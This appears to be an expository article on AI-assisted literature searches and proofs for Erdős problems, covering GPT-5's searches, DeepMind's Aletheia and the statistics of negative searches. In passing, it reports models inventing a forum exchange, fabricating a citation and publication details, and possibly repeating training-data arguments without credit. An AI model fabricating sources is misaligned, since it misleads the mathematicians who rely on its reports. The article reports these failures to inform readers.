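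The result that Sawhney and Sellke brought to Bloom's site for #750 was already on another list of Erdős problems. A page on Fan Chung's website of Erdős's graph problems, *Any graph with many large independent sets is almost bipartite*, gives the bound (1 − ε)m/2 and cites the 1982 paper. According to Google DeepMind, Erdős posed the question in 1994 as a generalization of the case he had already proved.

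### #1043: the shadow of a polynomial

A polynomial is monic if its highest power of z has coefficient 1. For a monic polynomial f, let E be the set of complex numbers z with |f(z)| ≤ 1. Projecting E at right angles onto a line gives its shadow on that line. In 1958 Erdős, Herzog and Piranian asked in *Metric properties of polynomials* whether, for every f, there is a line on which this shadow has length at most 2.

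If f(z) = z, then E is a disc of radius 1 and its shadow has length 2 on every line, so no bound below 2 could hold. If f(z) = z² − 1, then E is a figure of eight lying along the real axis. Its shadow has length 2√2, or about 2.83, on that axis but only 1 on the imaginary axis, so the answer for this polynomial is yes.

Christian Pommerenke showed in 1961 that the answer is no in general. In a remark between two theorems, he wrote that a shape he called the "5-Stern", German for a five-pointed star, leads to a set E whose shadow is longer than 2.386 on every line. For the star itself, he cited his 1959 German paper *Über die Kapazität ebener Kontinuen*.

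The number comes from a measure of size called capacity. The capacity of a disc is its radius, and the capacity of a straight segment is a quarter of its length. For a monic polynomial, E always has capacity 1. Pommerenke also had an approximation theorem: for any suitable shape of capacity 1, such as a star, some polynomial has a set E arbitrarily close to that shape. So he only needed a shape of capacity 1 with a long shadow in every direction.

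Take five equal segments that meet at a point, with equal angles between them. If each has length 4^(1/5), about 1.3195, raising the points of the star to the fifth power gives the segment from 0 to 4. That segment has capacity 1, and it follows that the star does too. The star's shadows are the same as those of the regular pentagon with corners at its tips, and the shortest of these has length

4^(1/5) · (1 + cos 36°) ≈ 2.387,

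just above Pommerenke's figure. The same calculation gives 2.381 for a star with three segments and 2.317 for one with seven, which would explain why he chose five.

A much simpler example is enough to show that the answer is no. Let f(z) = z⁵ − 1. Whenever z⁵ is a real number between 0 and 2, |f(z)| is at most 1. The set E therefore contains a star whose five segments have length 2^(1/5), about 1.149. By the pentagon calculation, the star's shadow on every line has length at least 1.149 × 1.809, or about 2.078. Someone who tried this polynomial could have settled #1043 in a few lines without finding Pommerenke's paper. His remark raises the length to 2.386. In the theorem that follows, he also proved that the shadow on some line is always shorter than 3.30, so the best bound lies between those two numbers.

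Erdős, Herzog and Piranian had posed #1043 along with 15 other problems, and Pommerenke's 1961 paper, which was not obscure, solved several of them. But people overlooked its remark on #1043, which does not restate the question and identifies it only by a note in brackets to compare "Problem 10a" in one of the references. According to Sawhney and Sellke, even the reviewer for MathSciNet, the database in which mathematicians summarize one another's papers, left the remark out. A reader who noticed it would still have had to go to the German paper, whose title means "On the capacity of plane continua" and mentions neither polynomials nor projections.

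### More than matching words

Sawhney and Sellke write that to identify the papers for #515, #750 and #1043, GPT-5 had to read them in detail and "apply a genuine understanding of mathematics". The evidence for this is strongest for #1043, where the model had to find a passing remark, recognize that it answered the problem without stating it, and follow the argument into a paper in another language. The evidence is weaker for #515. The model had to connect a question about entire functions with a theorem about subharmonic ones, but Lewis, Rossi and Weitsman point out the connection themselves. The evidence is weakest for #750, because the paper the model found already contained the short deduction.

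We also can't tell from a correct reference how GPT-5 found it. GPT-5 could have recognized the connection when it read the theorem, seen it on another web page, or remembered it from training. This matters for judging how well GPT-5 understands mathematics, but not for deciding whether a problem is still open.

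## October 2025 to January 2026: searches that found nothing

In October 2025, Sawhney and Sellke asked GPT-5 about nearly 700 problems. For most of them, it found neither a solution nor any progress worth reporting. Soon afterwards, Bloom, Tao and others also began to report on Bloom's website when a search with GPT-5 or another model had found nothing. Sawhney and Sellke give the threads for #689 and #990 as examples.

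In their chapter of Bubeck and colleagues' paper, Sawhney and Sellke call a report that a search found nothing a "soft certificate" that the solution is unlikely to be in the published literature. In mathematics, a certificate lets another person check a claim quickly. A negative search gives the reader nothing to check, which is presumably why they add "soft". The value of a negative search depends on how often such searches miss a solution that exists.

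### The wiki's table of searches

The AI contributions wiki has a table of literature searches. A copy whose newest entries date from 8 January 2026 has 65 rows:

| Outcome | Rows |
|---|---|
| Full solution found | 19 |
| Partial result found | 24 |
| Nothing significant found | 17 |
| Marked as a failure | 5 |

Taken at face value, the table shows that 29% of searches found a full solution. The October search found one for about one problem in seventy, and at that rate it would take about 1,300 searches to find 19 full solutions. People may have chosen problems that looked easy, which would raise the success rate, but most of the gap must come from searches that nobody entered in the table. The October search alone found nothing for more than 600 problems, yet the table has only 22 rows for searches that found nothing.

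The wiki warns about selective reporting. In a post on 17 January, Tao (2026) explained that people who try an AI tool on an open problem and fail have little incentive to report it, and that reports of failure are less likely to spread on social media than reports of success. Tao recommended *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a project by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that records both failures and successes. Its labels for the models' answers include "incorrect", "trivial" and "technicality", the last for an answer that fits the wording of a problem but not its intent. From that record, Tao estimated the true success rate on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two". His estimate is for AI tools applied to open problems in general, not for literature searches alone.

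Selective reporting also makes the certificates less useful. If a problem's thread contains no reports of unsuccessful searches, a visitor can't tell whether nobody has looked or ten people have looked and not reported it.

### #707: a counterexample older than the question

A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers in which no difference between two members occurs twice. For example, {1, 2, 4} is a Sidon set because its differences are 1, 2 and 3. A perfect difference set modulo v is a set whose differences, counted around a clock with v hours, give every number from 1 to v − 1 exactly once. The set {1, 2, 4} is also a perfect difference set modulo 7, because counting the other way around the clock gives the remaining differences, 6, 5 and 4.

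Erdős conjectured that one can extend any finite Sidon set to a perfect difference set modulo some v. For instance, {1, 5, 15} extends to {1, 2, 5, 15, 17} modulo 21. He posed the problem in at least 16 papers published between 1976 and 1997 and offered $1,000 for an answer. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (Alexeev and Mixon, 2025) showed that {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} is a counterexample. While preparing the paper, Alexeev and Mixon learned that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample in 1947, almost thirty years before Erdős first posed the problem.

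Hall's method also works for the newer example. Suppose that a perfect difference set B modulo v contains 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13. By a counting argument, v = q² + q + 1, where q + 1 is the number of members of B. Call a number x modulo v special if 2x is in B. Hall used two facts proved by Reinhold Baer. If q is odd, neither B nor any shifted copy of B contains more than two special numbers. If q is even, the special numbers are exactly the members of B or of one shifted copy.

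The numbers 1, 2 and 4 are special, because their doubles 2, 4 and 8 are in B. All three are also in B, so q can't be odd. If q is even, the special numbers form a copy of B. This copy shares 1, 2 and 4 with B, and two different copies share only one member, so it must be B itself. Every member of B is therefore special, including 8, so 16 is also in B. But then 16 − 13 = 4 − 1, and no difference can occur twice in a perfect difference set.

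Hall's own example was {−8, −6, 0, 1, 4}, or {1, 3, 9, 10, 13} with 9 added to each number. Alexeev and Mixon had done a "reasonably deep literature search" before starting but had not found it. They report that no language model could find it either, even when told that the result existed. They came across Hall's paper by accident while looking for support for a related conjecture.

Alexeev and Mixon suggest several reasons for the models' failure. Hall mentioned the counterexample only in passing, after a theorem. No mathematician seems to have pointed out its connection to Erdős's conjecture, so the models had no later paper or web page to learn it from. Even Richard Guy did not notice it, though his book *Unsolved Problems in Number Theory* cites Hall's paper two sentences before it states the conjecture. A paywall may also have kept most of Hall's paper from the models. When Alexeev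 and Mixon searched Google for a passage from its first page, they found a match, but they found none for text from later pages. The sentence that led them to the paper happened to be on the first page.

Hall's published answer could go unnoticed despite the $1,000 prize because people who follow a problem watch for new papers, and his was already almost thirty years old when Erdős first asked the question. Hall also wrote about projective planes, a subject that Alexeev and Mixon think is less familiar to the people who usually work on Erdős problems.

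The find was so unexpected that they wondered whether Hall's proof had a known flaw. To check, they worked with ChatGPT, which had failed to find Hall's counterexample, to write a proof in Lean. The proof took about a week of full-time work, ran to more than 6,000 lines, and confirmed that Hall was right.

Part of the question is still open. According to a copy of the site's entry from January 2026 in *Open-access mathematical research insights*, every Sidon set of two or three numbers extends to a perfect difference set, but nobody knows whether every Sidon set of four does.

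### #481, #434 and #330

On 1 December 2025, a search for a published solution to #481 found nothing. On 3 December, the solution turned up in a 1982 paper by David Klarner.

The problem starts with the number 1 and several functions of the form ax + b, where a and b are whole numbers. The first round applies every function to 1, and each later round applies every function to each result of the previous round. Erdős and Graham asked for a proof that some round must contain a repeated number if the reciprocals of the a's add up to more than 1. For example, the reciprocals for 2x + 1, 2x + 2 and 2x + 3 add up to 3/2. The first round gives 3, 4 and 5. The second gives 7, 8, 9 from 3, then 9, 10, 11 from 4, and 11, 12, 13 from 5, so 9 and 11 each occur twice.

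The general proof is a matter of counting. After k rounds, each result comes from applying k functions in some order. Suppose that the first function occurs n₁ times, the second n₂ times, and so on, and write P for the product a₁^(n₁) · a₂^(n₂) ⋯. Whatever the order, the result is at most (1 + bk)·P, where b now stands for the largest of the added constants. Next, expand

(1/a₁ + … + 1/aᵣ)^k.

Each choice of n₁, …, nᵣ contributes the number of possible orders divided by P. The expression grows exponentially with k because the sum in brackets is greater than 1, but the number of choices grows only like a power of k. So for large k, some choice has more orders than there are whole numbers up to (1 + bk)·P, and two of those orders must give the same result.

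Erdős and Graham wrote that "it is surprising that [this problem] offers difficulty", according to the copy of the site's entry in *Open-access mathematical research insights*. The entry adds that Kevin Barreto independently found essentially the same proof as Klarner and posted it in the comments.

*On orbit sets generated by semigroups* (2025) describes how Klarner looked for conditions under which a set of such functions has no "relation", meaning that applying them in two different orders never gives the same function. Specialists say that a set with no relation generates a free semigroup. In those terms, the answer to #481 is that functions whose reciprocals add up to more than 1 never generate a free semigroup. Bloom's statement of the problem uses none of these terms, so a model has to make the translation itself, as GPT-5 did for #515.

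Searches also missed solutions to #434 and #330. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 434* states the first question in Lean. The question is which k whole numbers between 1 and n leave the most whole numbers that can't be made by adding them in any combination, with repetition allowed, and whether the answer is the k largest. The chosen numbers must have no common factor greater than 1, since otherwise infinitely many numbers can't be made. For n = 5 and k = 2, the choice {4, 5} leaves out six numbers (1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 11), while {3, 5} leaves out only four (1, 2, 4 and 7).

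Mathematicians call this subject the Frobenius problem or the money-changing problem. Géza Kiss's Hungarian-language thesis on it has a section called "The Erdős–Graham conjecture" in the chapter on how many numbers cannot be represented. An English search using the wording of Bloom's statement could easily miss work like this.

### What the October search missed

Google DeepMind's December check gives a rough idea of how often searches fail. It found the solutions to #333, #591 and #705 that GPT-5 had missed. Feng and colleagues report that their system also located solutions to #992 and #1105. It solved #397, #659, #935 and #1089 itself, but people later found that all four had already been solved.

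The wiki shows that #1079 was on the site by 13 October, so the seven problems with lower numbers were almost certainly there when GPT-5 searched. The other two, #1089 and #1105, were probably there by the end of the month, but may have been added after the search.

The October search therefore missed at least eight solutions, counting #481. GPT-5 found ten, or 56% of the 18 known lost solutions. The figure rises to 59% without #397, whose earlier source is a problem from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. The true rate is probably lower, because the total excludes solutions that nobody has found yet. Sawhney and Sellke also made several queries per problem on average, so a single query per problem would probably find fewer.

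### How much a negative search lowers the odds

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 open problems on a list, or 5%, have a lost solution. Suppose also that a search finds a lost solution half the time, a little less often than the October figures suggest, and never reports one that doesn't exist. One search of the whole list then finds 25 solutions. It finds nothing for the other 975 problems, but 25 of those still have a lost solution. The chance that any one of the 975 has a lost solution has fallen from 5% to 25/975, or about 2.6%.

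In general, if p is the chance of a lost solution before the search and s is the chance that a search finds it, a negative search leaves a chance of

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

When p is small, this is close to p(1 − s), so if a search that detects existing solutions half the time finds nothing, the risk roughly halves. A forgotten problem with a 20% chance of a lost solution still has about an 11% chance after one such search.

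More searches lower the chance further, but how far depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. If each search is independent of the others, the second finds half of the remaining 25 solutions, the third half of what is then left, and so on. Now suppose instead that 20 of the 50 solutions are out of reach for every model, perhaps because they are behind a paywall, and that each search finds any of the other 30 with probability 5/6. The first search again finds 25 on average, so after one round nobody could tell the two cases apart. Later searches separate them:

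| Negative searches | Chance of a lost solution if searches are independent | Chance if 20 of the 50 are out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| 1 | 2.56% | 2.56% |
| 2 | 1.30% | 2.15% |
| 3 | 0.65% | 2.08% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 2.06% |

In the second case, the chance never falls below 20/970, or 2.06%, however many searches people run. Someone who treated five negative searches as independent would underestimate this chance by a factor of more than twelve.

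The second case is closer to what happens on Bloom's site, because language models learn from much of the same text and are blocked by the same paywalls. People also tend to give them the same statement of the problem, so a misprint like the one in #1041 affects every search that uses that statement. For #707, the models failed to find Hall's counterexample even when told there was something to find.

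A second attempt with a different request can still find what the first one missed. GPT-5 had answered Guruswami and Gopalan's question about error-correcting codes with an invented forum exchange. They eventually got a correct proof from it that half of the proposed number of checks was always necessary, then learned that Noga Alon had published the same argument nearly three years earlier. When someone asked GPT-5 Pro afresh for information about the problem, it named Alon's paper. Bubeck and colleagues note that the mathematicians already knew of the paper by then.

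A different kind of search therefore adds more than repeating the same one. For #707, someone could have asked a specialist in projective planes or given a model the full text of the journals.

A search can correctly report that no paper answers a question and still omit a paper whose methods can answer it. The wiki records a search on 15 December that found nothing significant on #728. An AI system then produced a proof, and Carl Pomerance showed in a short note that the methods of one of his earlier papers also solve the problem. Tao still regards the AI-generated proof as the first to address #728 explicitly, partly because the original wording was poor and allowed trivial solutions. To answer #728 from Pomerance's earlier paper, the model doing the search would have had to notice that the paper's methods applied and then work out the proof.

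## December 2025: Google DeepMind checks 700 open problems

In October Sawhney and Sellke had asked GPT-5 to find published solutions. Two months later Feng and colleagues gave Bloom's list to an AI system that can also write its own solutions. They started with the 700 problems still listed as open and got 13 answers to the questions Erdős had intended. Nine of the 13 were already in the literature.

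Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, is an agent, meaning a program that calls a language model many times and uses each reply to decide what to do next. The model is a version of Google's Gemini called Deep Think. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Aletheia works in a loop in which a generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for mistakes, and a reviser tries to repair them. Aletheia could also open papers and web pages, so its answer to a problem might be a proof, a citation or a mixture of the two.

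The verifier checks proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Lean would have given a firmer check, but Feng and colleagues point out that very little research mathematics exists in Lean, so a system confined to it can't use most known theorems. They add that an expert must still decide whether the Lean version of a problem matches the original.

### From 700 problems to 13 answers

Aletheia ran from 2 to 9 December 2025, and its verifier marked 212 of the 700 answers as potentially correct. A team of mathematicians then graded those 212. Most of the mathematicians were not specialists in the relevant fields, so they worked quickly, at the risk of some errors, and cut the pool to 27. A smaller group of experts reviewed these carefully and consulted outside specialists when an answer was correct but might not be new.

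| Stage or outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers the verifier judged potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers the mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Wrong | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the question Erdős intended | 13 |

The other 12 of the 212 answers received no clear mark, in some cases because the question was open-ended.

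More than two-thirds of the gradable answers that the verifier passed had fundamental errors. The verifier still cut the number of answers the mathematicians had to look at for each one that counted from about 54 to about 16. It is unknown how many correct answers it rejected, because the mathematicians graded only the ones it passed.

Some of the grading was a matter of judgement. Five mathematicians read Aletheia's first answer to #1051, a problem about irrational sums of series, and four accepted it. The fifth thought it too loose, because its only justification for an important step was that "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences" implied it. They could not settle the disagreement, so the published paper uses an answer from another run.

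Thirteen answers from 700 problems is just under 2%. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of language models in formal mathematics, warns against treating this as a rate of successful proofs. As *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains, the 13 include problems for which Aletheia only located an existing solution, and nobody had established independently that all 700 were really open. (The survey uses the figures from the first version of the study, five new solutions and eight already in the literature. The revised version of February 2026 has four and nine.)

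The four new solutions are to #652, #654, #1040 and #1051. For #654 and #1040, Aletheia answered only one of several questions, and its solution to #652 follows immediately from published results. Feng and colleagues judge that none of the four would make a research paper by itself, and that some are no harder than student exercises. They tentatively call #1051 "slightly non-trivial". Several mathematicians later generalized that solution with Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think, and the result became a research paper.

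### Fifty correct answers to the wrong question

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 were mathematically worthless because they relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend. Usually, Aletheia had used a different but equally legitimate meaning of a technical term, because nobody had given it the conventions that Bloom explains on the site.

One such term was "convolution". The convolution of two functions f and g at a number n is the sum of the products f(a)g(b) over certain pairs of positive whole numbers a and b. Additive convolution uses the pairs with a + b = n, while Dirichlet convolution uses those with ab = n. If both functions always equal 1, the additive convolution at 6 is 5 and the Dirichlet convolution is 4. A correct proof about one kind of convolution may not help answer a question about the other.

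Aletheia also confused weak and strong completeness. In one common usage, a set is complete if every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct members, and strongly complete if this remains true after removing any finite number of members. The powers of 2 are complete, because every number can be written in binary, but not strongly complete, because removing 1 leaves only even sums.

In other cases, a slip or omission on the website or in Erdős's own writing had made the problem too easy. Bloom's entry for #918, as copied in *Open-access mathematical research insights*, records an example that did not involve Aletheia. The problem is about a graph whose subgraphs of a certain infinite size have limited chromatic number. In one paper Erdős asked for that number to be exactly ℵ₀, the size of the set of whole numbers. A visitor to the site pointed out that this is trivially impossible,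 because a subgraph may leave out edges, and a subgraph with no edges needs only one colour. Bloom therefore uses the wording of an earlier paper by Erdős and András Hajnal, which asks for at most ℵ₀.

Lean cannot catch a mistake like this because it checks a proof only against the statement someone has typed in. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a later run in which an agent searched for Lean proofs of all 353 Erdős problems then in a public collection and resolved nine. Lean does reject invalid proofs automatically, so mathematicians using this method avoid most of the work of weeding out wrong answers like Aletheia's 137.

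### #75: a condition missing from Erdős's own paper

The flaw in #75 was much harder to see than the one in #918. If a graph has chromatic number ℵ₁, the next infinite size after ℵ₀, even an endless list of colours numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on is not enough to colour it. The problem on the site was whether there is such a graph in which, for every ε > 0, every sufficiently large finite set of n vertices contains an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) vertices.

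Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem of Lambie-Hanson, in *On the growth rate of chromatic numbers of finite subgraphs*. The theorem provides graphs of uncountable chromatic number in which any finite subgraph that needs many colours must be enormous, with the size set by any function one likes. Aletheia chose a function for which a subgraph that needs k colours, where k is at least 3, has at least 2^(2^(k−3)) vertices. It follows that log₂ log₂ n + 3 colours are enough for any large number n of vertices. The vertices of any one colour form an independent set, so the largest such set has at least

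n / (log₂ log₂ n + 3)

vertices. The denominator grows more slowly than any power of n, so this eventually exceeds n^(1−ε). For n = 65,536, seven colours are enough, and some independent set has at least 9,363 vertices. If ε is 0.2, the problem asks for only about 7,132.

The proof is correct, but outside experts told Feng and colleagues that the question was not the intended one, which also requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ vertices. Lambie-Hanson's graph has 2^ℵ₁ vertices, a larger infinity, according to the abstract of *On the growth rate of dichromatic numbers of finite subdigraphs* (2019). Erdős and colleagues stated the problem correctly in 1982, in the paper that GPT-5 found for #750, and Erdős did so again in a 1995 paper. He left the condition out of another 1995 paper, and Bloom's version matched that one. Open-access mathematical research insights' *Problem #75*, a copy of the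 entry from January 2026, cites the 1982 paper but still lacks the condition.

Lambie-Hanson also proves that the graph can have just ℵ₁ vertices if one adds the diamond axiom to the usual axioms of set theory. Aletheia's argument then works unchanged, so the answer to the intended question is yes under that axiom. The argument does not give an answer from the usual axioms alone.

Erdős had suggested that the independent set might even contain a fixed fraction of the n vertices. Another of Google DeepMind's internal models solved this stronger version, again without the limit on the number of vertices. The vertices of its graph are pairs (x, y) with x < y, taken from a very large ordered set, and the edges join (x, y) to (y, z). For any n vertices, if a separate coin toss puts each element that occurs in them in a left or a right group, each pair has a 1/4 chance of starting in the left group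 and ending in the right. Some result of the tosses therefore gives at least n/4 such pairs. No edge joins two of them, because their shared element would have to be in both groups.

The mathematicians had to repair another step of this proof by assuming the continuum hypothesis, which says that ℵ₁ is the size of the set of real numbers. They also removed a reference the model had invented. They later found essentially the same argument in the 1982 paper, and could not easily tell from the logs whether the model had rediscovered the argument or reproduced it.

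### Published answers to #591, #705, #992 and #1105

In five of its 13 answers, including the one to #333, Aletheia identified an explicit solution in the literature.

Problem #591 is about ordinals, which describe the order of lists that can continue past infinity. The ordinal ω is the order of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Putting ω copies of that list one after another gives ω², and ω copies of ω² give ω³. After all these finite powers comes ω^ω, and much later comes ω^(ω²). In a list with this last order, every pair of members is coloured red or blue. The problem is whether the list must contain either three members whose pairs are all blue or a sublist, also of order ω^(ω²), whose pairs are all red.

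Copies of the site's entries in *Open-access mathematical research insights* report that the property holds for ω², fails for ω³ and every higher finite power, and holds again for ω^ω, so the smaller cases do not suggest an obvious answer for ω^(ω²). The property does hold there, and according to Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 591*, Rene Schipperus and Carl Darby proved this independently. Schipperus published a more general theorem in 2010, which Aletheia cited, but Darby never published his proof. UCSD's *Ordinal Ramsey*, a page on an older website of Erdős problems, mentions a further unpublished result by Darby and Jean Larson, which replaces the three blue members with four. Aletheia correctly added that the property fails for five, but its argument was invalid and Feng and colleagues left it out.

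Bloom's site already implied the answer to #591. Problem #118 is whether an ordinal with this property for three blue members must also have it for every larger finite number. According to the copy of the entry in *Open-access mathematical research insights*, the answer is no, and ω^(ω²) is a counterexample because the property fails there for five. But ω^(ω²) is a counterexample only if the property holds there for three, which is the question in #591. Yet a copy of the entry for #592 from mid-January 2026 still lists ω^(ω²) as the first open case.

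Problem #705 is about unit distance graphs, whose vertices are points in the plane and whose edges join points exactly one unit apart. Some of these graphs need four colours. The girth of a graph is the length of its shortest cycle, and a graph of large girth looks like a tree near any vertex. A tree needs only two colours, so large girth might reduce the number needed. Erdős asked whether three colours are enough for every finite unit distance graph of sufficiently large girth.

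Paul O'Donnell answered Erdős's question by constructing unit distance graphs of arbitrarily large girth that need four colours, in his 1999 doctoral thesis at Rutgers University and in two papers in the journal *Geombinatorics* in 2000. People who worked on such graphs knew this well. Bucić and Davies (2023), in *Geometric graphs with exponential chromatic number and arbitrary girth*, recount the question's history and credit O'Donnell with settling it. Soifer (2024), in *O'Donnell Earns His Doctorate*, a chapter of a book on mathematical colouring, calls the results "sensational". Open-access mathematical research insights' *Problem #705*, a copy of Bloom's entry, cites a 56-vertex graph that O'Donnell had found in 1994 but not his thesis.

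Problem #992 concerns how evenly the fractional parts of αx₁, αx₂, … (the parts after the decimal point) are spread between 0 and 1, where x₁, x₂, … is an increasing sequence of whole numbers and α is a number between 0 and 1. If they are evenly spread, an interval covering a tenth of that range should contain about a tenth of the first N. The discrepancy D(N) is the largest difference, over all intervals, between the actual and expected counts. Erdős asked whether, for almost every α, D(N) is at most √N times a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of log N.

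István Berkes and Walter Philipp showed in 1994 that the answer is no. They constructed a sequence for which, for almost every α, D(N) exceeds some positive multiple of √(N log N) infinitely often, so the extra factor for this sequence is at least (log N)^(1/2). Open-access mathematical research insights' *Problem #992*, a copy of the site's entry, does not mention their paper. It does cite R. C. Baker's 1981 theorem that the factor is never much larger than (log N)^(3/2). Berkes, Fukuyama and Nishimura cite the two results side by side in *A metric discrepancy result with given speed*. The title of the 1994 paper mentions trigonometric series and uniform distribution, but not discrepancy or Erdős.

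Problem #1105 is about the largest number of colours that can be used on all the edges between n points without creating a "rainbow" copy of a given graph, which is one whose edges all have different colours. For a triangle the maximum is n − 1. One way to reach it is to number the points and colour each edge according to its higher-numbered end, with a different colour for each number. The two edges that meet at a triangle's highest-numbered corner then have the same colour. Erdős, Miklós Simonovits and Vera Sós conjectured formulas for longer cycles and for paths.

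Juan José Montellano-Ballesteros and Víctor Neumann-Lara settled the question for cycles in their 2005 paper "An anti-Ramsey theorem on cycles". Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1105* records their exact formula. Bloom's statement of the problem uses both "anti-Ramsey" and "cycle", so a keyword search could have found the paper. Open-access mathematical research insights' *Problem #1105*, a copy of the site's entry, already credited a proof for paths to Long-Tu Yuan but gave no answer for cycles. Yuan (2021) says in the abstract of his preprint, *Anti-Ramsey numbers for paths*, that the result confirms the 1970s conjecture.

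Aletheia cited both papers correctly, except that it invented publication details for Yuan's, which was still an unpublished preprint. The preprint contains the claimed theorem, so the answer to #1105 does not change. But anyone who relied on the citation would have thought a journal had reviewed the proof.

### Obscurity and difficulty

Feng and colleagues attribute the "open" status of the problems Aletheia resolved to obscurity rather than difficulty. They think the right expert could easily have solved any of them, except perhaps #1051. The four cases above support the first claim but complicate the second. O'Donnell's theorem was famous among mathematicians who study colourings of the plane, but nobody had noticed that it answered a question on Bloom's list. Schipperus and Darby had to do substantial new work to solve #591, so it was easy in 2025 only because someone could look up the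 answer. The conclusion also does not extend to the other 687 problems, which may include many hard ones, because Aletheia was more likely to succeed on problems that were easy or already solved.

The longest and most laborious part of the study was checking whether each correct answer addressed the intended question and whether someone had already published it. At one stage the mathematicians counted nine new solutions. The first version of the paper, in January 2026, listed five, and the February revision moved #935 out of that group after van Doorn recognized a construction he had posted on Bloom's site. The count fell each time because the team or its readers found earlier work, not because a proof was wrong.

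Feng and colleagues may still have missed earlier solutions, so they call their classification at best an upper bound on novelty. They find it plausible that people discovered even the remaining solutions years ago, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, and did not think them worth publishing.

On Tao's advice, the researchers emphasized how many answers were wrong and how many were irrelevant. They wrote that people who say AI is "accelerating science" often present only its successes and leave out the time others spend checking its output, correcting subtle errors and searching for earlier sources.

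## December 2025 to February 2026: AI proofs of results already published

In the winter of 2025–26, a published solution often turned up only after a model had produced its own proof and people had announced the proof as new. Tao wrote in January 2026 that this had happened with most of the Erdős problems AI tools had solved by then. Feng and colleagues call this independent rediscovery, and they put four of Aletheia's 13 answers in this group. They also warn that a rediscovery may not be independent, because a model can repeat an argument from its training data without crediting anyone, which they call "subconscious plagiarism".

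### #1026, #333 and #897

Problem #1026 is about monotone subsequences, which are terms picked in order from a sequence so that they only rise or only fall. Erdős's wording was vague. In one precise version, the sequence consists of k² different positive numbers that add up to 1. Some monotone subsequence must then have a sum of at least 1/k, and no larger bound holds for every such sequence. For example, if four nearly equal numbers are ordered like 2, 1, 4, 3, no monotone subsequence has more than two terms, so the largest sum is about 1/2.

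The proof can be very short. For each term x, let a be the largest sum of a rising subsequence that ends at x, and let b be the largest sum of a falling one. The square for x has side x and its top right corner at the point (a, b). If a later term y is larger than x, it extends the rising subsequence, so its square lies to the right of the square for x. If y is smaller, it extends the falling subsequence, so its square lies above. The squares therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a square whose side S is the largest sum of any rising or falling subsequence. The k² terms add up to 1, so the total area of their squares is at least 1/k², and S is at least 1/k.

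People first announced the AI-assisted solution to #1026 as new. A day later a paper from 2016 turned up with the result.

The announcement about #333 was more prominent. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof he and Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. According to Quanta Magazine, he wrote that to the best of their knowledge it was "the first case of an LLM fully autonomously resolving an Erdős problem" that humans had not already resolved. A few hours later, another user of the site pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper with Donald Newman.

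Problem #333 concerns sets of density zero, whose share of the numbers up to N shrinks to zero as N grows. The question is whether, for every such set A, there is a set B with far fewer than √N members up to N whose pairwise sums include all of A. A set with b members has at most b(b + 1)/2 pairwise sums, so producing every number up to N takes on the order of √N members. Fewer might be enough to produce A, since A is sparse.

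Erdős and Newman showed that for almost every choice of n numbers up to N, B needs at least n/log N or √N/2 members, whichever is smaller. A counting argument explains why. A set B with √N/2 members has only about N/8 sums, so the chance that n randomly chosen numbers are all among them is at most about 8^(−n). There are at most roughly N^(√N/2) possible sets B. If n is N^0.6 and N is large, the product of these two quantities is close to zero, so for most choices of n numbers, no B of this size has all of them among its sums. Each such choice contains only a tiny share of the numbers up to N, so combining choices for a series of rapidly growing values of N gives an infinite set A of density zero for which no suitable B exists.

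The 1977 paper proves the theorem about finite sets and refers to the last step only as a familiar process. A reader therefore had to add a short argument to get from the theorem to the answer.

Aletheia had cited the paper earlier that month. But Feng and colleagues were holding back their results until they had checked all of them, so Barreto and Price could not have learned of the paper from the website. Waiting kept the team from making some false announcements, but it also left other people working on a problem whose answer the team already had.

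Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to "put greater focus on literature search" for problems marked as open. He said this had now happened to him twice and was "quite gut-wrenching". With Problem #897, too, an earlier published solution turned up after an AI had produced a proof.

### #397 and an olympiad problem

Central binomial coefficients are the numbers in the middle of every second row of Pascal's triangle: 2, 6, 20, 70, 252 and so on. The m-th is C(m) = (2m)!/(m!)². Problem #397 is to determine whether two products of central binomial coefficients, all different, can be equal in only finitely many ways.

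Aletheia found infinitely many. For every whole number k from 3 upwards,

C(k) · C(2k − 2) · C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) · C(2k) · C(8k² − 8k + 1).

When k is 3, this becomes C(3) · C(4) · C(50) = C(2) · C(6) · C(49). The first two factors multiply to 20 · 70 = 1,400 on the left and 6 · 924 = 5,544 on the right. C(50) is exactly 3.96 times C(49), and 1,400 · 3.96 = 5,544, so the two sides are equal.

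The proof uses only the rule C(x)/C(x − 1) = 2(2x − 1)/x. Applied to the four smaller coefficients, the rule shows that they make the left side (2k − 1)²/((4k − 1)(4k − 3)) times the right. The two large coefficients are consecutive, and because x = 8k² − 8k + 2 = 2(2k − 1)², their ratio is the reciprocal of that factor, so the two sides are equal.

After Aletheia's run, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the startup Harmonic, together produced the same counterexample. Someone later noticed that the question was essentially a problem from the 2012 test for selecting China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. One person had called it "too easy" in an online discussion of that test.

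The two systems, which come from different companies, may have arrived at the same formula because their training data shared a source, since olympiad problems and their solutions circulate widely online. It may also be the natural formula to try. Feng and colleagues conclude only that some open Erdős problems have completely elementary solutions, and say they are content to give up any claim to priority.

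### #659 and #935

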